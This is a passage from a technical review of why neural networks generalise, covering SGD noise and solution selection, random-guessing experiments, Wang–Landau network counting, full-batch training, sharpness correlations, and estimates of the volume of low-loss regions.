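The singular values in Corlouer and colleagues' study describe the function that the whole network computes, but not how that function is divided among the layers. Their theory fixes this division by assuming that the layers are balanced. In *Learning the identity*, Arditi, Xie and colleagues (2026) studied the division directly, on a task where the best function returns its input.

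Their network has two layers, each of which adds a learned correction to its input:

$$f(x)=(I+W_2)(I+W_1)\,x$$

The target for each input is the input plus random noise. Setting both matrices to zero gives the best possible function, as does any other pair for which the second layer undoes the first. With one-dimensional inputs and $a_i=1+w_i$, the average loss is $(a_1a_2-1)^2$ plus a constant, the same landscape as in the two-weight example. Runs with a learning rate of 0.01 and a batch size of one ended at the balanced points (1, 1) or (−1, −1), depending on where they started, as Ziyin and colleagues' result on noise balance predicts.

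To predict the result in higher dimensions, Arditi and colleagues add a term to the average loss:

$$L+\frac{\eta}{4}\,\bigl\langle\|\nabla\ell_B\|^2\bigr\rangle$$

The brackets denote an average over batches, and $\nabla\ell_B$ is the gradient on one batch. The extra term corrects for the finite size of SGD's steps. Every perfect solution has the same $L$, so this term determines which one SGD finds.

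Suppose the noise in the answers has variance $v$ along some direction, and the first layer stretches that direction by a factor $a$. The second layer must then shrink it by the same factor to keep the output unchanged. Apart from a constant, the contribution to the extra term is $a^2+v/a^2$, which is smallest when $a=v^{1/4}$. For $v=4$, the sum is 5 without stretching ($a=1$) and 4 with $a=\sqrt2$, so the extra term is smaller when the first layer stretches the direction, even though the second layer undoes the stretch.

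Arditi and colleagues tested this with 16-dimensional inputs. When the noise had the same variance in every direction, 16 runs of two million steps ended with layers close to rotations or reflections, which stretch nothing. When the variance differed between directions, the stretching factors in five runs closely followed the fourth-root law. A penalty on large weights moved these factors towards 1, but not all the way. In a three-layer network, only the first and last layers depended on the differences in variance.

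Here, noise changed which solution training found as well as how fast it got there, although every solution computes the same function. The learning coefficient can't explain the choice, because it is the same at every perfect solution. The two layers must multiply to the identity, which imposes $16^2=256$ independent constraints, and $\lambda$ is half the number of constraints, or 128.

Rewriting each correction as a product of two matrices, $W_i=P_iR_i$, does not change the set of possible functions, but it greatly changes training. As in Ziyin and colleagues' product of two weights, every minibatch gradient is zero when all the factors are zero, so the extra term is smallest when the corrections are zero. In six runs for each setting, starting from the same nonzero corrections, the corrections collapsed towards zero in the factored versions but not in the direct ones. Corrections also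 collapsed in networks with ReLUs.

This collapse ends at a point where all the curvatures are zero, but $\lambda$ doesn't have to be lower there. With one-dimensional inputs, the excess loss near zero is approximately $(p_1r_1+p_2r_2)^2$. The low-loss volume around zero shrinks like $\sqrt\varepsilon$, so $\lambda=1/2$, the same as at the other perfect solutions. In this case, SGD's apparent preference for a degenerate solution comes from its noise vanishing there, not from a lower learning coefficient.

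The predictions include only the first correction for step size, and Arditi and colleagues found discrepancies when the inputs and the label noise varied along different axes. The experiments relied on label noise, new examples at every step and a constant learning rate.

### From toy landscapes to large networks

One small landscape can disprove a general claim. The line in $(w_1^2+w_2^2)^4w_1^4$ shows that SGD does not always move to a connected solution with a lower learning coefficient, and the identity task shows that SGD can reach one solution more often than another with the same $\lambda$. Small landscapes also let researchers trace a mechanism step by step, as with the zigzag towards the origin.

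These simulations don't show how often the mechanisms operate in large networks, because the experimenters chose the landscape, the starting points and the noise. In the simulations, SGD stopped completely only where every curvature was zero. Granziol estimates that up to 4% of the curvatures in VGG-16 are clearly different from zero, so noise can still act in up to about 640,000 directions. Motion in those directions may also push the weights towards more degenerate solutions, depending on how the curvature changes from place to place. Corlouer and Macé add that developers don't usually train large language models to convergence, so training may end before the weights get close enough to a degenerate minimum for the trap to matter.

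## Experiments that find networks without gradient descent

Every training run in those simulations followed a gradient, so it is hard to isolate the effect of the landscape. Drawing networks at random removes the gradient's influence. If training finds good solutions because they fill most of the low-loss volume, a network drawn at random from the low-loss region should do about as well on new data as a trained one.

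The simplest way to draw such a network is to choose every weight at random from a fixed prior, test the network on the training examples, and start again unless it gets all of them right. The first network that passes is a random sample from the prior restricted to the weights that fit the data.

### Three claims about volume

An explanation based on volume can rest on any of three claims. Exact sampling is the claim that SGD ends at each weight setting with the probability the posterior assigns to it. Basin sampling is the claim that SGD ends in each basin with probability proportional to the basin's posterior mass, but may favour some points within a basin over others. The volume hypothesis concerns the landscape, not any algorithm. Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, define it as the claim that, among the weights that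 fit the training data, those that generalise well have much more prior probability than those that don't.

Suppose basin A holds 90% of the posterior mass and basin B holds 10%. If 90% of training runs end in A, always close to its centre, then basin sampling holds but exact sampling fails. If most networks in both basins generalise well, the volume hypothesis holds, even if every run ends in B.

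Guessing can test two of these claims. If random networks do clearly worse than trained ones, SGD isn't sampling that posterior exactly, and volume can't be the whole reason why trained networks generalise. Basin sampling could still be true, because SGD might reach unusually good points within each basin. Equal average accuracy wouldn't prove exact sampling, which also requires SGD to find each function as often as a Bayesian sampler does.

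The volume hypothesis also needs an assumption about training, because SGD can reach a rare kind of solution from a badly chosen starting point, like the one in Liu and colleagues' experiment.

### Random guessing on small tasks

Huang, Emam and colleagues (2020) gave an early hint that the optimiser matters less than people thought in *Understanding Generalization through Visualizations*. They trained an image-recognition network with 11 gradient methods and two methods that don't use gradients. All the trained networks generalised far better than a linear model, and Huang and colleagues attributed much of this to the geometry of the loss.

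In *Loss Landscapes are All You Need*, Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023) first confirmed on a toy problem that a network can fit its training data and still do badly on test data. They fitted 11 training examples with a loss that also forced the network to fail on five test examples. They then compared SGD with guess and check and with pattern search, which tries changes to the weights and keeps those that lower the loss. With few training examples, both alternatives reached test accuracy comparable to SGD's.

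Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, traced this result to the starting weights. Chiang and colleagues had drawn each weight uniformly between −1 and 1. The scale of the weights doesn't affect guessing, because multiplying a ReLU layer by a positive number doesn't change which class gets the highest score, but it has a large effect on SGD. The cross-entropy loss falls at a rate of 0.27 per unit of extra lead when the correct class is ahead by 1, but only about $2\times10^{-9}$ when it is ahead by 20. Large starting weights give large scores, so SGD nearly stops as soon as it classifies the training examples correctly, leaving some of them barely on the correct side of the decision boundary.

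Peleg and Hein generated 2,000 LeNet networks with each method, using 16 images of the digits 0 and 7. With Chiang and colleagues' starting weights, networks trained by SGD averaged 83.6% accuracy on new images and guessed networks averaged 82.8%. They then used Kaiming initialisation, the usual practice of scaling the starting weights to the size of each layer. The SGD average rose to 96.3% and the guessing average hardly changed, so guessed networks made more than four times as many errors as those trained by SGD.

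Random networks that fit the same 16 images still did far better than chance, which is about 50% here. They beat chance by about 33 points, compared with 46 for SGD. The architecture and the prior therefore account for about 33 points of SGD's advantage, which is a weaker form of what Chiang and colleagues proposed.

The two methods are hard to compare because guessing accepts any network that gets the answers right, however narrowly, while SGD goes on widening the margin. The random networks are therefore typical of networks with a higher loss than the trained ones, and good solutions could take up a larger share of the volume at lower loss. Peleg and Hein partly addressed this by stopping SGD after one pass through the data, when its losses (corrected for the scale of the weights) were similar to those of random networks. The SGD-trained networks were still more accurate at equal loss.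 In another test, they started SGD from random networks that already fitted the data, and it improved almost all of them. This shows that SGD could reach better solutions from typical ones, but not whether it had to leave the basin to do so, so basin sampling remains possible.

### Why the normalisation matters

Chiang and colleagues also concluded that guessing improves as networks get wider. Scaling up the weights lowers the loss without changing any decision, so they divided each network's output by the product of its layers' Frobenius norms (the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries). They then compared networks whose normalised loss fell within the same range.

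This puts wide networks at a disadvantage. A layer that copies its input has a norm of 2 if it has 4 neurons and 10 if it has 100, although neither layer stretches its input. The same function can therefore get a higher normalised loss in a wider network. Peleg and Hein instead divided by the steepest slope of the output with respect to the input, measured over the training and test images. With this correction, the accuracy of random networks at a given loss fell with width instead of rising.

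Because changing the normalisation reversed the conclusion, Peleg and Hein relied mainly on average test accuracy, which needs no normalisation. SGD's accuracy improved with width on every task they tried, while the accuracy of guessing stayed about the same. The probability that a random network fits the training data also didn't change with width. They concluded that the benefit of width comes from SGD. Extra depth made guessing less accurate and left SGD's accuracy the same or worse, so they attributed the effect of depth to the architecture.

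These experiments all use two-class tasks with at most 32 training examples, because larger tasks would take too many guesses. Random labels for 32 two-class examples are all correct about once in four billion attempts. With ten classes and 600 examples, the chance is $10^{-600}$. Networks have better odds because they are not random functions, but the number of guesses needed still grows exponentially with the number of examples.

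### Estimating volume without guessing

Physicists have methods for measuring volumes too small to find by guessing. *Correlation between entropy and generalizability in a neural network* (2022) applied one to a small network that separates points on a spiral. The paper calculated entropy, the logarithm of the volume of weights with a given training loss and test accuracy. Among networks with no training errors, the test accuracy with the largest volume was very high, and it rose with network depth.

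Entao Yang, Xiaotian Zhang and colleagues extended this to further tasks, including predicting house prices and recognizing handwritten digits, in *High-entropy Advantage in Neural Networks' Generalizability* (2025). They used molecular dynamics, which treats the weights as moving particles, to estimate how the low-loss volume is spread over different levels of test performance. The level with the largest volume was generally equal to or better than what carefully tuned SGD achieved. This supports the volume hypothesis and goes beyond it, since typical low-loss networks would then perform better than trained ones. According to the journal version, *High entropy advantage in neural networks generalizability* (2026), the advantage was greater in narrower networks and, in one example, disappeared when the network was wide enough.

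Zhang, Shang and colleagues (2025), in *Is Grokking a Computational Glass Relaxation?*, found a larger advantage for random solutions in grokking, where a network fits its training data long before it starts to generalise. In such cases, a random solution generalises better than the one where the trained network first makes no training errors. They argue that gradient-based training settles too quickly and gets stuck in solutions that generalise badly.

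### What theory proves about random networks

Alexander and colleagues replaced the network with a simpler problem in which they could prove how guessing behaves. The task is to recover a matrix $W^*$ from a few measurements, each of which is a weighted sum of its entries. The model writes its estimate as a product of $d$ matrices:

$$W=W_d\,W_{d-1}\cdots W_1$$

The number of factors is the depth, and the inner dimension $k$ is the width. The theory also covers some models with a nonlinear function between the factors. The experiments used 15 measurements of a $W^*$ with 25 entries, which left ten independent combinations of entries unmeasured. But $W^*$ had rank one, so nine numbers are enough to specify it, and a method biased toward low rank could recover the unmeasured combinations.

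They proved that guessing gets worse with width until it is no better than ignoring the data. Each entry of a two-factor product of width $k$ is a sum of $k$ random terms. As $k$ grows, the entries become closer to independent Gaussian numbers with equal variance. For such numbers, the measured combinations contain no information about the unmeasured ones, so a guess that fits the measurements is right about the rest only by luck. With a Gaussian prior, the advantage over ignoring the data is at most proportional to $1/\sqrt k$.

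Depth has the opposite effect. A product of many random matrices stretches one direction far more than the others. If each factor doubled the ratio between two directions, ten factors would make it 1,024. Deep products are so close to rank one that any of them fitting suitable measurements must be close to $W^*$. Alexander and colleagues proved that the probability of a bad guess is at most a constant divided by the depth.

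This contradicts Peleg and Hein's finding that depth does harm, but the choice of target explains the difference. Depth makes random products nearly rank one, and the theorem assumes that the correct answer has exactly rank one. A deeper image network need not match its task in this way. The width theorem is also limited, because it requires an antisymmetric nonlinearity, which excludes ReLUs, and keeps the accepted training loss fixed as the width grows. A stricter threshold at each width might still give good guesses.

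A positive result for ReLU networks rests on an argument that Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko trace to earlier work on guessing. If a random draw computes the target function with probability $p$, guess and check needs at most about $1/p$ draws on average. A network that is wrong on 10% of inputs fits $n$ examples with probability $0.9^n$. With $p=10^{-20}$ and 460 examples, the chance that such a network fits all the examples before a correct one is drawn is less than one in ten. The number of examples needed grows with $\log(1/p)$ rather than with the number of weights.

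In *Deep lifts*, Madhow and Wang (2026) show that $p$ is large enough to be useful if a much smaller network can fit the data. They build near-copies of the small network inside the large one. The extra neurons get strongly negative biases, so they always output zero, and the weights leading out of them can take any value. If the small network has width 5 and the large one has width 100, 95% of the weights in each hidden layer after the first are free. Buzaglo and colleagues had proved a similar result for weights restricted to a finite set of values. With continuous weights, exact copies have zero volume, so Madhow and Wang also let the copied weights vary slightly and check that the output barely changes.

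Their bound on the error of a random fitting network is, up to constants and logarithms,

$$\frac{w\,d\,W D}{n}$$

where $w$ and $d$ are the width and depth of the small network, and $W$ and $D$ those of the large one. With $w=5$, $d=2$, $W=100$ and $D=5$, the product is 5,000, while the network has more than 40,000 weights. The bound gets weaker as $W$ increases, so it doesn't contradict Alexander and colleagues' result that guessing fails in very wide models with a fixed number of measurements. It also tolerates some wrong labels, but at a cost of about $W$ times the fraction that are wrong. One wrong label in a hundred is enough to make it uninformative at width 100.

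An upper bound of this kind can show that random networks eventually generalise, but not whether they generalise as well as trained networks with the same data.

### Counting binary networks

In *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026) set out to reconcile Peleg and Hein's results with those of Yang and colleagues. They suspected that the results differed because of the amount of training data, and measured random networks at sizes too large for guessing.

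In their networks every weight is either +1 or −1, so volume means the number of networks. The base model has 75,958 weights, the deeper one has an extra layer, and the wider one has twice as many hidden neurons. Let $g(A,Q)$ be the number of networks with training accuracy $A$ and test accuracy $Q$. Among networks with no training errors, the counts fall off steeply on both sides of the most common $Q$, so guessing would almost always produce that test accuracy.

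The Wang–Landau algorithm estimates these counts with a random walk that learns to avoid places it has already been:

1. Set the estimate of $g$ to 1 for every pair of accuracies, and set a factor $f$ to about 2.718.
2. Flip a few randomly chosen weights (three to nine here), and measure the new accuracies $A'$ and $Q'$.
3. Accept the change with probability $\min\bigl(1,\;g(A,Q)/g(A',Q')\bigr)$. Otherwise stay put.
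4. Multiply the estimate for the current pair by $f$ and record the visit.
5. When the walk has visited all pairs about equally often, clear the record of visits, replace $f$ with its square root, and continue until $f$ is almost exactly 1.

Suppose one pair of accuracies has a thousand times as many networks as another. An ordinary random walk would spend a thousand times as long there. With correct estimates, this walk accepts every proposed move from the common pair to the rare one but only one in a thousand in the other direction, so it spends equal time in both. Equal visits therefore indicate that the estimates are right, up to a constant factor.

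Pakman and colleagues ran several walks at once over overlapping ranges of accuracy and swapped networks between the walks. They counted only networks with at most five training errors and a test accuracy in a band around the peak. The longest run still took 645 hours.

The experiments used two sets of small images in ten classes, MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion-MNIST (clothing), with 30, 300 or 600 training examples. For the base model on MNIST with 30 examples, typical random solutions reached 28.5% and SGD reached 55.9%. With 600 examples, random solutions reached 75.0% and SGD reached 81.7%. The table gives the trained networks' lead over random ones in percentage points.

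| Images and model | SGD's lead at 30 | At 300 | At 600 | Full-batch lead at 30 | At 300 | At 600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, base | 27.4 | 11.7 | 6.7 | 30.2 | 16.6 | 13.5 |
| MNIST, deeper | 16.7 | 6.5 | 7.1 | 25.7 | 8.3 | 12.6 |
| MNIST, wider | 27.1 | 14.9 | 10.2 | 28.6 | 15.4 | 11.9 |
| Fashion-MNIST, base | 24.6 | 7.3 | 8.4 | 27.1 | 14.4 | 9.1 |
| Fashion-MNIST, deeper | 17.5 | 6.1 | 6.8 | 21.2 | 11.3 | 5.4 |
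| Fashion-MNIST, wider | 25.6 | 14.9 | 11.7 | 27.8 | 15.5 | 11.5 |

Every lead shrinks a lot between 30 and 300 examples. Between 300 and 600, SGD's lead grows slightly for the deeper model on MNIST and for the base and deeper models on Fashion-MNIST. These increases could be chance, because they are about a point or less and SGD's results typically vary by several points. The smaller decreases are uncertain for the same reason.

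Measuring the gap in percentage points can also overstate the convergence, because two accuracies have less room to differ as both approach 100%. For the base model on MNIST, random networks made 1.7 times as many errors as full-batch training with 30 examples and 2.2 times as many with 600. By this ratio, the advantage of full-batch training grew for all three models on MNIST but shrank for all three on Fashion-MNIST.

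The amount of data also doesn't fully explain the earlier disagreement. Yang and colleagues' digit experiment used 250 training images, fewer than the 300 at which Pakman and colleagues' random networks still trailed SGD by 6 to 15 points. But its network had only 362 weights, or about 1.4 per image, compared with about 250 per image in the base model. Perhaps the relevant quantity is how tightly the data constrain the weights, rather than the number of examples. That would fit Yang and colleagues' finding that random solutions have a greater advantage in narrow networks.

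Studies disagree about the effect of width. Pakman and colleagues found that random solutions were more accurate in their wider model than in the base model in five of six comparisons, by one to two and a half points. Peleg and Hein saw almost no change with width, and Alexander and colleagues proved a decline. Greater depth improved accuracy in three comparisons and reduced it in three.

Binary weights make the counts well defined without choosing a scale or bound for the weights. But they also make the landscape a set of isolated points, which has no curvature and no learning coefficient. Gradient descent can't update binary weights directly, so Pakman and colleagues used BinaryConnect, which keeps a continuous copy of each weight, updates that copy by its gradient, and uses only its sign when the network runs. The experiment compares typical and trained solutions in this setting, and its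 largest training set has 600 images. Any conclusion about whether the lead vanishes in ordinary networks with far more data is therefore an extrapolation.

Pakman and colleagues themselves doubt that volume is a basic explanation. Which solutions count as good depends on the test data, so saying that good solutions have a large volume doesn't explain why they do. They prefer to start from simplicity bias, the tendency of random weights to produce simple functions, and treat large volume as a consequence of it when the target is simple.

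### Whether the optimiser's advantage comes from noise

If trained networks beat random ones, something in the training selects better solutions. Minibatch noise can't be the source of their advantage, because the advantage is usually larger without it. In 16 of Pakman and colleagues' 18 comparisons, full-batch training had a higher average accuracy than SGD, although many of the differences were small relative to the variation between runs. Both versions used Adam with the same learning rate, so neither is plain gradient descent.

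Alexander and colleagues' comparison supports the same conclusion. They cite a theorem showing that gradient descent succeeds at matrix recovery when it uses the exact gradient and starts from very small weights. In that case, the starting point and the downhill path are enough for gradient descent to do better than guessing.

Geiping, Goldblum and colleagues (2021) tested whether noise is needed on a larger problem in *Stochastic Training is Not Necessary for Generalization*. They trained ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 with batches of 128 images, then with all 50,000 images in every step, and changed the full-batch procedure until it performed as well as small-batch training.

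| Training method | Steps | Validation accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| SGD | 117,000 | 95.70% |
| Full batch, otherwise the same settings | 300 | 75.42% |
| Longer training with a gentler learning-rate schedule | 3,000 | 87.36% |
| The same, with a limit on the gradient's length | 3,000 | 93.85% |
| The same, with a gradient penalty and a doubled learning rate | 3,000 | 95.54% |
| The same, with the penalty computed on smaller blocks | 3,000 | 95.68% |

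Longer training and the limit on the gradient closed about nine tenths of the gap. They let full-batch training make enough progress without becoming unstable, but don't imitate minibatch noise. This agrees with the earlier finding that too few updates had hurt large-batch training. Adding noise to the full gradient was no substitute. One version reached 79.25%, and another reached 61.41%, which was worse than with no noise.

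These runs still used random crops and flips of the images. To remove that randomness, Geiping and colleagues prepared ten altered copies of the dataset in advance and trained on all of them in every step. Full-batch training on these copies reached 95.11% accuracy, compared with 95.20% for SGD. Without any altered images, full-batch training reached 89.17% and retuned SGD reached 90.07%.

The gradient penalty accounts for most of the remaining tenth, and it does have a connection to noise. It is the same correction for finite step size that Arditi and colleagues used to predict which solution SGD finds. If $C$ is the covariance of the minibatch gradients, then

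$$\bigl\langle\|\nabla\ell_B\|^2\bigr\rangle=\|\nabla L\|^2+\operatorname{tr}C$$

so the penalty steers training away from places where minibatch noise would be strong. Geiping and colleagues computed it on fixed blocks of images, which keeps every step deterministic. They removed the randomness but put one of its average effects back in by hand. Adding the same penalty to SGD made no significant difference, as you would expect if SGD already has this bias.

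That result is compatible with theories in which noise acts like a steady force. In Li and colleagues' limit of small learning rates, the drift along a valley has no random part, so a suitable penalty could replace the noise. The result is harder to reconcile with theories in which random jumps determine which valley training ends up in. Full-batch training can also jump out of a sharp valley, because a large learning rate makes it overshoot, and Geiping and colleagues did see sudden spikes in the loss. But those jumps depend on curvature and step size, not on sampling of the data.

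Explanations based on the learning coefficient face a similar problem. If minibatch noise pulls SGD towards low $\lambda$, and low $\lambda$ is why networks generalise, then full-batch training must either reach similarly low $\lambda$ in another way or generalise for a different reason. Pakman and colleagues' binary networks can't be used to tell which is true, and Geiping and colleagues compared accuracies and loss plots, not learning coefficients.

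## Measurements on trained networks: curvature, volume and the learning coefficient

Researchers have to measure minima directly to learn which property training selects for and whether that property helps on new data, because test accuracy alone can't show either. Curvature, volume and the learning coefficient each need a different method, and each method has errors that affect how to read its results.

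### Adaptive sharpness and test error

Kwon and colleagues' adaptive sharpness is the largest rise in loss when each weight can change by up to a fixed fraction of its size. In *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* (2023), Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues compared it with test error in several hundred networks. In the ImageNet tests, they let each weight change by up to 0.2% of its size. They averaged the largest rise over random groups of 256 training examples.

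They also repeated the measurement after dividing each network's class scores by their spread. Without this step, greater confidence alone can flatten the loss, as Granziol had pointed out.

A rank correlation summarises the results. It is the share of all pairs of networks in which the sharper network has the higher test error, minus the share in which it has the lower one. A value of 1 means that the sharper network has the higher test error in every pair, and 0.3 means that it does in 65% of pairs.

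| Networks | Number | What differed between them | Correlation of sharpness with test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformers trained on ImageNet | 56 | Image alterations, weight penalties, dropout | Near zero or negative |
| CLIP, fine-tuned on ImageNet | 72 | Learning rate, length of training and other settings | No useful prediction on ImageNet, negative on unusual images |
| BERT, fine-tuned on sentence pairs | 50 | Random seed only | At most 0.04 |
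| ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 | 200 | Learning rate, image alterations and other settings | Strong within groups, weak overall |
| Transformers on CIFAR-10 | 200 | The same settings as for ResNet18 | Not consistently positive, and −0.68 in one version |

CLIP is a network trained to match images with captions, and BERT is a language model. Fine-tuning means training such a network further on a new task.

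The ImageNet transformers had test errors from 21.8% to 37.2%, so a good measure had large differences to detect. With normalised scores, sharpness separated networks trained with dropout or a similar method from those trained without one, but this split didn't match the differences in test error. Without normalisation, the flattest networks tended to have the highest test error.

The BERT networks are a cleaner test because only the random seed varied. They did almost equally well on ordinary test sentences. On one set of sentence pairs designed to catch networks that rely on shortcuts, their error rates ranged from 45% to 95%, and sharpness barely predicted which networks would fail.

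These results have two possible technical explanations. The first is that many of the large networks had not reached a minimum. Moving a distance $\rho$ up a slope $g$ with curvature $h$ raises the loss by about $g\rho+h\rho^2/2$. With $g=0.1$, $h=10$ and $\rho=0.002$, the slope adds 0.0002 and the curvature only 0.00002, so a sharpness measurement would mostly reflect the slope. Andriushchenko and colleagues therefore used only CIFAR-10 networks with at most 1% training error, and sharpness still failed to predict test error across all of them.

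Adaptive sharpness also isn't invariant under every function-preserving change in a transformer, such as rotating the query and key vectors together. This could make the results for transformers less clear, but it can't explain the results for ResNet18.

For ResNet18, sharpness tracked test error among networks trained with the same image alterations. When networks trained with different alterations were compared together, the correlation was weak, at 0.30 in one case and −0.36 in another. Petzka et al. and Keskar et al. had each found positive correlations by varying a few training settings on small image datasets. Such results can be correct for those networks but not hold when other settings change.

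### Why the learning rate matters

Sharpness correlated more reliably with the learning rate than with test error. On CIFAR-10, ResNets and transformers trained with higher learning rates had lower adaptive sharpness, especially within groups of networks with the same image alterations.

A high learning rate often helps when training starts from random weights, but it can do harm in fine-tuning. CLIP learned its features from a much larger dataset than ImageNet, and a high learning rate changes those features more than a low one does. The CLIP networks fine-tuned at high learning rates were flatter but did worse on drawings, sketches and other unusual images. High learning rates went with low sharpness in both situations, but their effect on test error depended on the starting weights.

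This supports the selection claim, since a training setting influences how sharp the solution is. It counts against a broad version of the generalisation claim, because the flatter solutions were sometimes worse.

Andriushchenko and colleagues used a simple model to show why no single measure of sharpness can work for all data. The model predicts $\sum_i\beta_ix_i$, where each coefficient $\beta_i=u_iv_i$ is a product of two weights. If the allowed weight changes are suitably scaled, the average rise in loss under random changes is proportional to $\sum_i|\beta_i|$, while the largest rise depends on $\max_i|\beta_i|$.

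The coefficients (1, 0, 0, 0) have a sum of 1 and a maximum of 1, while (0.4, 0.4, 0.4, 0.4) have a sum of 1.6 and a maximum of 0.4. The first solution is therefore flatter on average, and the second is flatter in the worst case. A small sum is a good sign if most of the true coefficients are zero, but a small maximum is a better sign if they are all about the same size.

These formulas assume that the inputs are completely uncorrelated, which requires at least as many examples as coefficients. With that many examples, only one set of coefficients fits the data best, so there are no other solutions to compare it with. When many solutions fit, the formulas can only be approximate. The approximation worked well in an experiment with 200 such networks and 200 coefficients, 90% of which were truly zero. The average-case measure had a rank correlation of about 0.8 with test loss, while the worst-case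 measure could even rank the networks in the opposite order.

Later evidence is also mixed. The results of Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams count against flatness, but in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize*, Fan, Sandlund and Ko found that networks trained on the same data did somewhat better when training led to larger low-loss regions. They reached these regions using small batches or sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), which lowers the largest loss near the current weights.

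### Measuring volume along random directions

Fan and his co-authors measured these regions with a method that Huang and colleagues had introduced in 2020. It starts at the trained weights, picks a random direction $u$, and moves along it until the loss crosses a chosen threshold. Call that distance $r(u)$. For a network with $d$ weights, the volume of the region is

$$V=V_d\,\bigl\langle r(u)^d\bigr\rangle$$

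where $V_d$ is the volume of a ball of radius 1 in $d$ dimensions and the brackets denote an average over directions. The formula covers only the part of the low-loss region that a straight line from the trained weights can reach without leaving it.

The average is exact over infinitely many directions, but any practical number of directions gives a result that is far too small. Suppose a valley has 1,000 directions, and its half-width is 1 in 500 of them and 100 in the other 500. Its true volume is $100^{500}$, or $10^{1000}$, times that of the unit ball. A random direction is a mixture of all 1,000, so the narrow ones stop it early. The distance follows

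$$\frac1{r(u)^2}=\sum_i\frac{u_i^2}{R_i^2}\approx\frac12\cdot1+\frac12\cdot\frac1{10{,}000}$$

where $R_i$ is the half-width in direction $i$. This gives $r\approx1.41$, and $1.41^{1000}$ is about $10^{150}$. A typical sample is therefore too small by about 850 orders of magnitude. Taking more samples hardly helps. The best of 1,000 random directions would still fall short by more than 800 orders of magnitude, because almost all of the true average comes from directions so rare that sampling never finds them.

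If the loss rises by $\varepsilon$ at the edge of a roughly quadratic valley, the distance $r$ from the minimum to the edge satisfies $r^2\approx2\varepsilon d/\operatorname{tr}H$ in most directions. Without a correction, the estimator therefore mostly ranks valleys by their average curvature, whereas the true volume depends on the product of all the half-widths.

### Sampling the flat directions more often

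In *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, Scherlis and Belrose reduce the shortfall by choosing wide directions more often. They multiply each random direction $u$ by a matrix $P$ with determinant 1, called a preconditioner, and correct for the uneven sampling:

$$V=V_d\left\langle\left(\frac{r(v/\|v\|)}{\|v\|}\right)^{d}\right\rangle,\qquad v=Pu$$

In the example, let $P$ multiply the 500 wide directions by 10 and divide the narrow ones by 10. Then $r/\|v\|$ is exactly 10 for every sample, and $10^{1000}$ is the correct answer.

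This works perfectly because the example's half-widths are known. For a real network, the ideal $P$ for a quadratic valley would come from the full Hessian, which is too large to compute. Scherlis and Belrose instead used the running averages of squared gradients that the Adam optimiser already stores for each weight.

The researchers could compare preconditioners without knowing the true volume, because a larger estimate is almost certainly better. The estimates average to the true volume and are never negative, so the chance of overestimating it by 100 orders of magnitude is at most $10^{-100}$. On a network with 4,810 weights, Adam's averages and the diagonal of the Hessian both worked much better than no preconditioner. The full Hessian barely helped, which surprised the researchers. They suggest the flattest directions at the minimum may not line up with the longest directions of the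 region.

### The volume around a language model

Scherlis and Belrose made two other changes to Huang and colleagues' method. First, they defined the region as the weights that give nearly the same predictions as the trained network, with an average Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of at most 0.01. Second, they measured the region's size as the probability that randomly drawn starting weights fall inside it. This keeps the result finite even when some weights can take any value, such as those attached to pixels that are blank in every image.

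For Pythia 31M, a language model with about 31 million weights, the estimated probability was 1 in $10^{3.6\times10^8}$. The denominator has 360 million zeros, or about 12 per weight. The estimator tends to give values that are too low, so the true probability is probably higher, but nobody knows by how much.

The probability fell throughout training, quickly at first and then more smoothly. Scherlis and Belrose expected this, because a network that has learned more takes more information to describe. The starting distribution may also contribute. Weights five standard deviations from zero have a probability density about 270,000 times lower than weights at zero. If training makes weights larger, the probability of drawing them can fall even when the region around them stays the same size.

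To compare good and bad solutions, they trained an image-recognition network with 3.4 million weights on CIFAR-10, then trained a second version with an extra loss term that rewarded wrong answers on a separate set of images. This "poisoned" network fitted the ordinary training images but generalised worse. At the end of training, it had a smaller volume than the normal network, with or without the preconditioner. Its volume was also smaller when measured on clean training images, where the two networks behaved alike.

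For much of training, however, the poisoned network had the larger volume. Its volume fell below the normal network's only after about 30,000 steps, around when its losses on validation images and poisoned images moved sharply apart. Before then, poisoning mainly slowed the network's learning, and a network that has learned less has a larger volume. A large volume can therefore mean that a network generalises well or that it has not learned much yet, so comparing volumes makes sense only between networks that fit the training data equally well.

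The final comparison supports the volume hypothesis only weakly, because the poisoned network had to meet an extra requirement, and any extra requirement tends to shrink the set of acceptable weights.

### A slope that disagrees with λ

Scherlis and Belrose also varied the tolerance. If the volume scales as the tolerance to the power $\lambda$, a log-log plot of volume against tolerance has slope $\lambda$. For Pythia, the slope was about $d/2$, where $d$ is the number of weights. The image-recognition network gave a similar result for tolerances between 0.00001 and 0.01. A nondegenerate minimum would give a slope of $d/2$, but published estimates of $\lambda$ for trained networks are lower.

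One of their two explanations is that they measured changes in the network's predictions rather than in the training loss, which is more degenerate. This is plausible, because many changes in a network's predictions leave its average loss the same. But rescaling layers or changing unused weights leaves even the predictions the same, so this explanation can account for a slope close to $d/2$ only if such redundancy is a small part of the total degeneracy.

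The other explanation is that the starting distribution limits how far the region extends in flat directions. By the volume law, this limit shouldn't raise the slope, because a flat direction cut off this way has the same length at every tolerance and so adds nothing to the exponent.

The estimator itself may be responsible for the slope of $d/2$. Suppose a loss depends on only 500 of 1,000 weights and is quadratic in those, so $\lambda=250$. Every random direction changes some of the 500 weights that matter, so the distance $r$ to the edge is proportional to $\sqrt\varepsilon$, and $r^{1000}$ is proportional to $\varepsilon^{500}$. The estimated slope is therefore 500, or $d/2$, which is twice the true exponent. Directions that lie entirely among the 500 irrelevant weights would correct the result, but random sampling never selects them. Using a fixed preconditioner doesn't help, since the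 loss still rises quadratically along a straight line in each sampled direction. This method would therefore give a slope of $d/2$ for many degenerate minima as well.

### More data, smaller minima

The poisoning experiment shrank the volume by adding wrong answers. Fan and colleagues instead studied the effect of adding more correct ones. They trained networks on different fractions of several datasets and measured the volume of the region where the loss on a given dataset stays below 0.1. They used 500 random directions, scaled to the size of the weights, without a preconditioner.

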